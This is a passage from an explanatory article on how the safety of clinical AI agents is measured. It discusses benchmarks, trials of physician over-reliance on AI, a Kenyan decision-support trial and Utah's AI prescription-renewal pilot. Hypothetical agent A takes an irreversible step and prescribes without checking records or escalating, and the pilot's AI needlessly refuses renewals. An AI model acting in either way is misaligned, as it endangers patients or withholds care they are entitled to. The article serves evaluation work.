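NOHARM tests a single written recommendation. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested another infusion at a slower rate, with drugs to reduce the risk. The researchers present Gemini's answer as weaker.

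The danger is similar to the one the invented man faced, but here the question mentions the reaction. Agent A might have avoided heparin if its question had also mentioned the reaction. A multi-turn test can show whether the agent finds the warning before it acts, and what it does if it finds the warning too late.

#### An early error becomes a fact

An agent might write "no earlier drug reactions" in its first note without opening the old records, then read the note a day later and treat the statement as something a person has checked. MedChain comes closest to testing this because it carries an agent's mistakes from stage to stage, but its scores average over all errors and don't show how many of the mistakes carried forward were dangerous.

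#### The plan stays the same when the results change

Agent B's choice of fondaparinux is reasonable only while the man's kidneys work. If they fail on the third day, the drug will build up and could cause serious bleeding, so agent B has to notice the new result and change its plan.

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians view language models, concludes that the models are prone to diagnostic inertia, or holding on to an early diagnosis. It does not establish how often this happens in treatment. A benchmark could measure it by changing one important result partway through each case:

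revision rate = (plans the agent changed correctly) ÷ (cases in which the new result required a change)

The test would also need results that should not change the plan. Otherwise, an agent that rewrote its plan after every blood test could score well.

#### An irreversible step comes too early

The same study describes a model that recommended a large infusion of fluid for a patient whose kidneys were failing after heart failure. Too much fluid can overload a weak heart, and failing kidneys are slow to remove it. A doctor who reads this advice can reject it before the patient receives the fluid, but not if an agent has already acted on it.

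A benchmark could list the irreversible steps in each case and the evidence that should come before them. Then

unconfirmed rate = (irreversible steps taken without the required evidence) ÷ (irreversible steps taken)

Agent A gave one irreversible drug without checking for earlier reactions, so its rate is 100%. The required evidence would have to depend on how urgent the case is. Doctors sometimes start an anticoagulant before the scan if an embolism is likely and waiting is risky, so a rule that always required the scan first would penalize them.

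#### The agent does not call for a human

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a proposal for using agents in kidney care, recommends that safety tests count failures to escalate, meaning cases in which the agent should have called a person and did not. Two rates are needed:

missed escalation = (cases that needed a human in which the agent carried on) ÷ (cases that needed a human)

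needless escalation = (other cases in which the agent called a human) ÷ (all other cases)

An agent that escalates everything scores perfectly on missed escalation but saves no one any work. Some benchmarks, such as MedAgentBench in its potassium task, penalize an agent for stopping to consult a doctor.

#### A human approves the plan without checking it

A doctor may approve a long plan because its first few steps look sensible. None of the benchmarks covered so far includes a doctor reviewing the plan, so they can't measure this danger. The table matches each of the five dangers with the nearest existing score.

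| Danger | Nearest existing score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Early error taken as fact | MedChain's scores with and without corrected input | How many of the errors were dangerous |
| Plan not revised | Specialists' ratings of AMIE's plans over three visits | How often the agent missed a needed change |
| Irreversible step too early | None | |
| Missed escalation | Safe-Psych's rates for diagnosing and abstaining | Treatment decisions |
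| Approval without checking | None, although trials have tested single answers | Plans with many steps |

### How well do doctors catch AI errors?

Several trials from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether doctors notice bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

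Physicians who received only correct AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice had no effect on the three cases without it, the loss on the cases with it was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that consulting the AI was optional and about 70% of participants did so.

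Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources. The system raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The table shows what happened in those 48 decisions.

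| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the right answer | Gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the AI's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a citation and to change their answer.

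Agreement with a wrong suggestion is not always over-reliance, because doctors and AI systems can make the same mistake independently. To estimate how often this happens, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, also generated suggestions that physicians never saw. Physicians agreed with wrong suggestions 55.8% of the time when they could see them and 38.8% of the time when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 38.8% rate shows that most of the agreement could have occurred without the AI.

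Published rates of over-reliance also depend on which decisions the researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimating the share of tumor cells in tissue samples gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the 7% is not comparable with the 35% (17 of 48) in Chanda and colleagues' study.

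In the later NOHARM study, 101 physicians wrote management plans with and without AI help. GPT-5.4 improved the plans on average, but many physicians barely used it, and they often left out appropriate steps it had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's own.

Warnings may help doctors decide which advice to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice if serious errors were rare and the light was nearly always green.

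All of these studies tested fairly short answers. A plan with 20 steps should be harder to check, but researchers would have to confirm that by planting one dangerous step in plans of different lengths. The share of cases in which a dangerous step reaches the patient would be

harm reaching the patient = (share of cases with a dangerous step) × (1 − share that the reviewer catches)

If an agent takes a dangerous step in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 65% of them, 1.75% of patients are exposed to a dangerous step. If a better agent takes one in only 2% of cases, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches just 10%, care is no safer because 1.8% of patients are still exposed.

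Agent A's plan would be especially easy to approve, because diagnosing an embolism, confirming it with a scan and prescribing a standard anticoagulant looks like ordinary good care. The reviewer could catch the error only by opening the old discharge summary, the step agent A skipped.

### What should a good score allow?

Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue in *PLOS Medicine* that benchmarks should score the whole trajectory on three dimensions:

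- Action appropriateness is whether the agent takes sensible steps at the right time.
- Process safety is whether it avoids unsafe steps, such as recommending treatment without checking for contraindications.
- Resource stewardship is whether it avoids needless tests, procedures, referrals and costs.

The researchers also want benchmarks to accept a range of good practice instead of one answer. They would test more autonomous agents more strictly, and they expect agents mainly to support clinicians for the foreseeable future.

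A process safety score would penalize agent A every time it prescribed without opening the old records, not just in the rare case where this causes harm. But the article doesn't specify how to combine an agent's results on the three dimensions, or what score would be good enough for a given level of autonomy.

*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* similarly argues that the more an agent can do, the more evidence and oversight it needs. Under this view, a good benchmark score might be enough to let an agent draft a plan for a doctor, but not to let it prescribe.

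Wu and colleagues stress that many patients have trouble seeing a specialist, and that in NOHARM, doing nothing was more dangerous than following any of the models. This is a good reason to compare an agent with the care patients would otherwise get. It's a weaker argument for letting the agent act alone, since most patients who wait for a specialist still have a primary care doctor.

Even a perfect benchmark score leaves a lot of uncertainty about rare harm. If an agent makes no severe errors in a set of independent cases, the upper limit for its true error rate, with 95% confidence, is roughly

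upper limit = 3 ÷ (number of cases)

An agent that makes no severe errors on 100 test cases could still make them in up to 3% of similar patients. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a severe error, and those cases would have to resemble the patients the agent will treat. A good score therefore mainly justifies a supervised trial, although a poor one is a good reason to keep the agent from acting.

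### Trials with real patients

Few such trials exist. Ardic (2026) reviewed the evidence on clinical agents in November and found mostly technical tests and early prototypes, with little evaluation in routine care.

The largest relevant trial tested a language model that advises clinicians, rather than an agent that acts. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, built the model into its patient record system. The model checks the clinician's notes during a visit and warns about possible mistakes, but the clinician makes every decision. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the model, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

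Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Clinicians with the AI wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

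Better plans did not clearly improve patients' health in the trial, which is a reason for caution about process scores. Under the nephrology proposal, a lack of short-term benefit should not count as failure if the process improves. That's reasonable when the benefit takes years to appear, but if researchers applied this rule to every trial, almost no result about patients' health could count against an agent.

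Reviewers linked none of the 33 deaths and hospitalizations to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues caution that this does not establish safety, because the trial was too small to detect rare harm. Detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

In the same trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5%, and the experts judged 716 of the clinicians' decisions about it (71.6%) unjustified. In at least 521 of those 716, the clinician followed the advice only in part or not at all, so under-reliance was the larger problem among these alerts.

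Microsoft's MAI-DxO is at an earlier stage. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have begun a study with real patients in the emergency department and the hospital, according to an October report in Korean, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The news report includes no results.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced the first state-approved program in which an AI can legally help decide on prescription renewals (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Patients ask Doctronic's AI system to renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The state agreed not to enforce its professional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026).

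The system's limits keep it from making many dangerous decisions. It can renew about 190 common drugs for up to 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting a new drug, changing a treatment plan or handling addictive drugs. It could not have made agent A's mistake, because heparin would have been a new prescription.

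Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, when a physician reviewed every request. The table converts the percentages to counts per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | The first reviewer agreed with about 655. For about 22, neither the first nor the second reviewer approved on the information the AI had gathered |
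| Do not renew; pass to a physician | 280 | Reviewers found about 193 appropriate and 87 too cautious |

The 22 are possible missed escalations, and the 87 are possible needless ones. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, which should reduce the 87 but may increase the 22. The program's own physicians did the reviews, and a renewal counted as appropriate if it got one approval out of two, so the real number of questionable renewals could be higher. The state has started an independent review.

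In August, the program was still in its first phase. In the second phase, Doctronic will check 10% of cases. The original plan, according to Healthesystems, was to check every renewal decision for the next 1,000 patients in that phase. A 10% sample would probably reveal a common problem but would have only a one in ten chance of including any given dangerous renewal.

After about three months, the Utah office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit. The state's medical licensing board called for a halt to the program in the spring. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that board members learned of the program from the news, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing it is a doctor. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state had in effect given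 a medical license to something that is not human. Bressman and other experts want AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, but they do not oppose it.

### Where the FDA draws the line

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, but a 2016 law exempts certain software that only advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on the exemption, including for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

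An agent that prescribes without a professional reviewing each decision seems to fall outside this exemption, but AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. For now, the main limits on Doctronic's system are in its contract with the state.

The exemption for software that only gives advice depends on whether a professional can check the reasoning, not on whether they will. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could read every source, yet they gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where a citation seemed to support the AI's mistake. Agent A could cite the 2026 embolism guideline to justify heparin. The citation would be real, and heparin would be the right treatment for most patients with an embolism, but not for this man.
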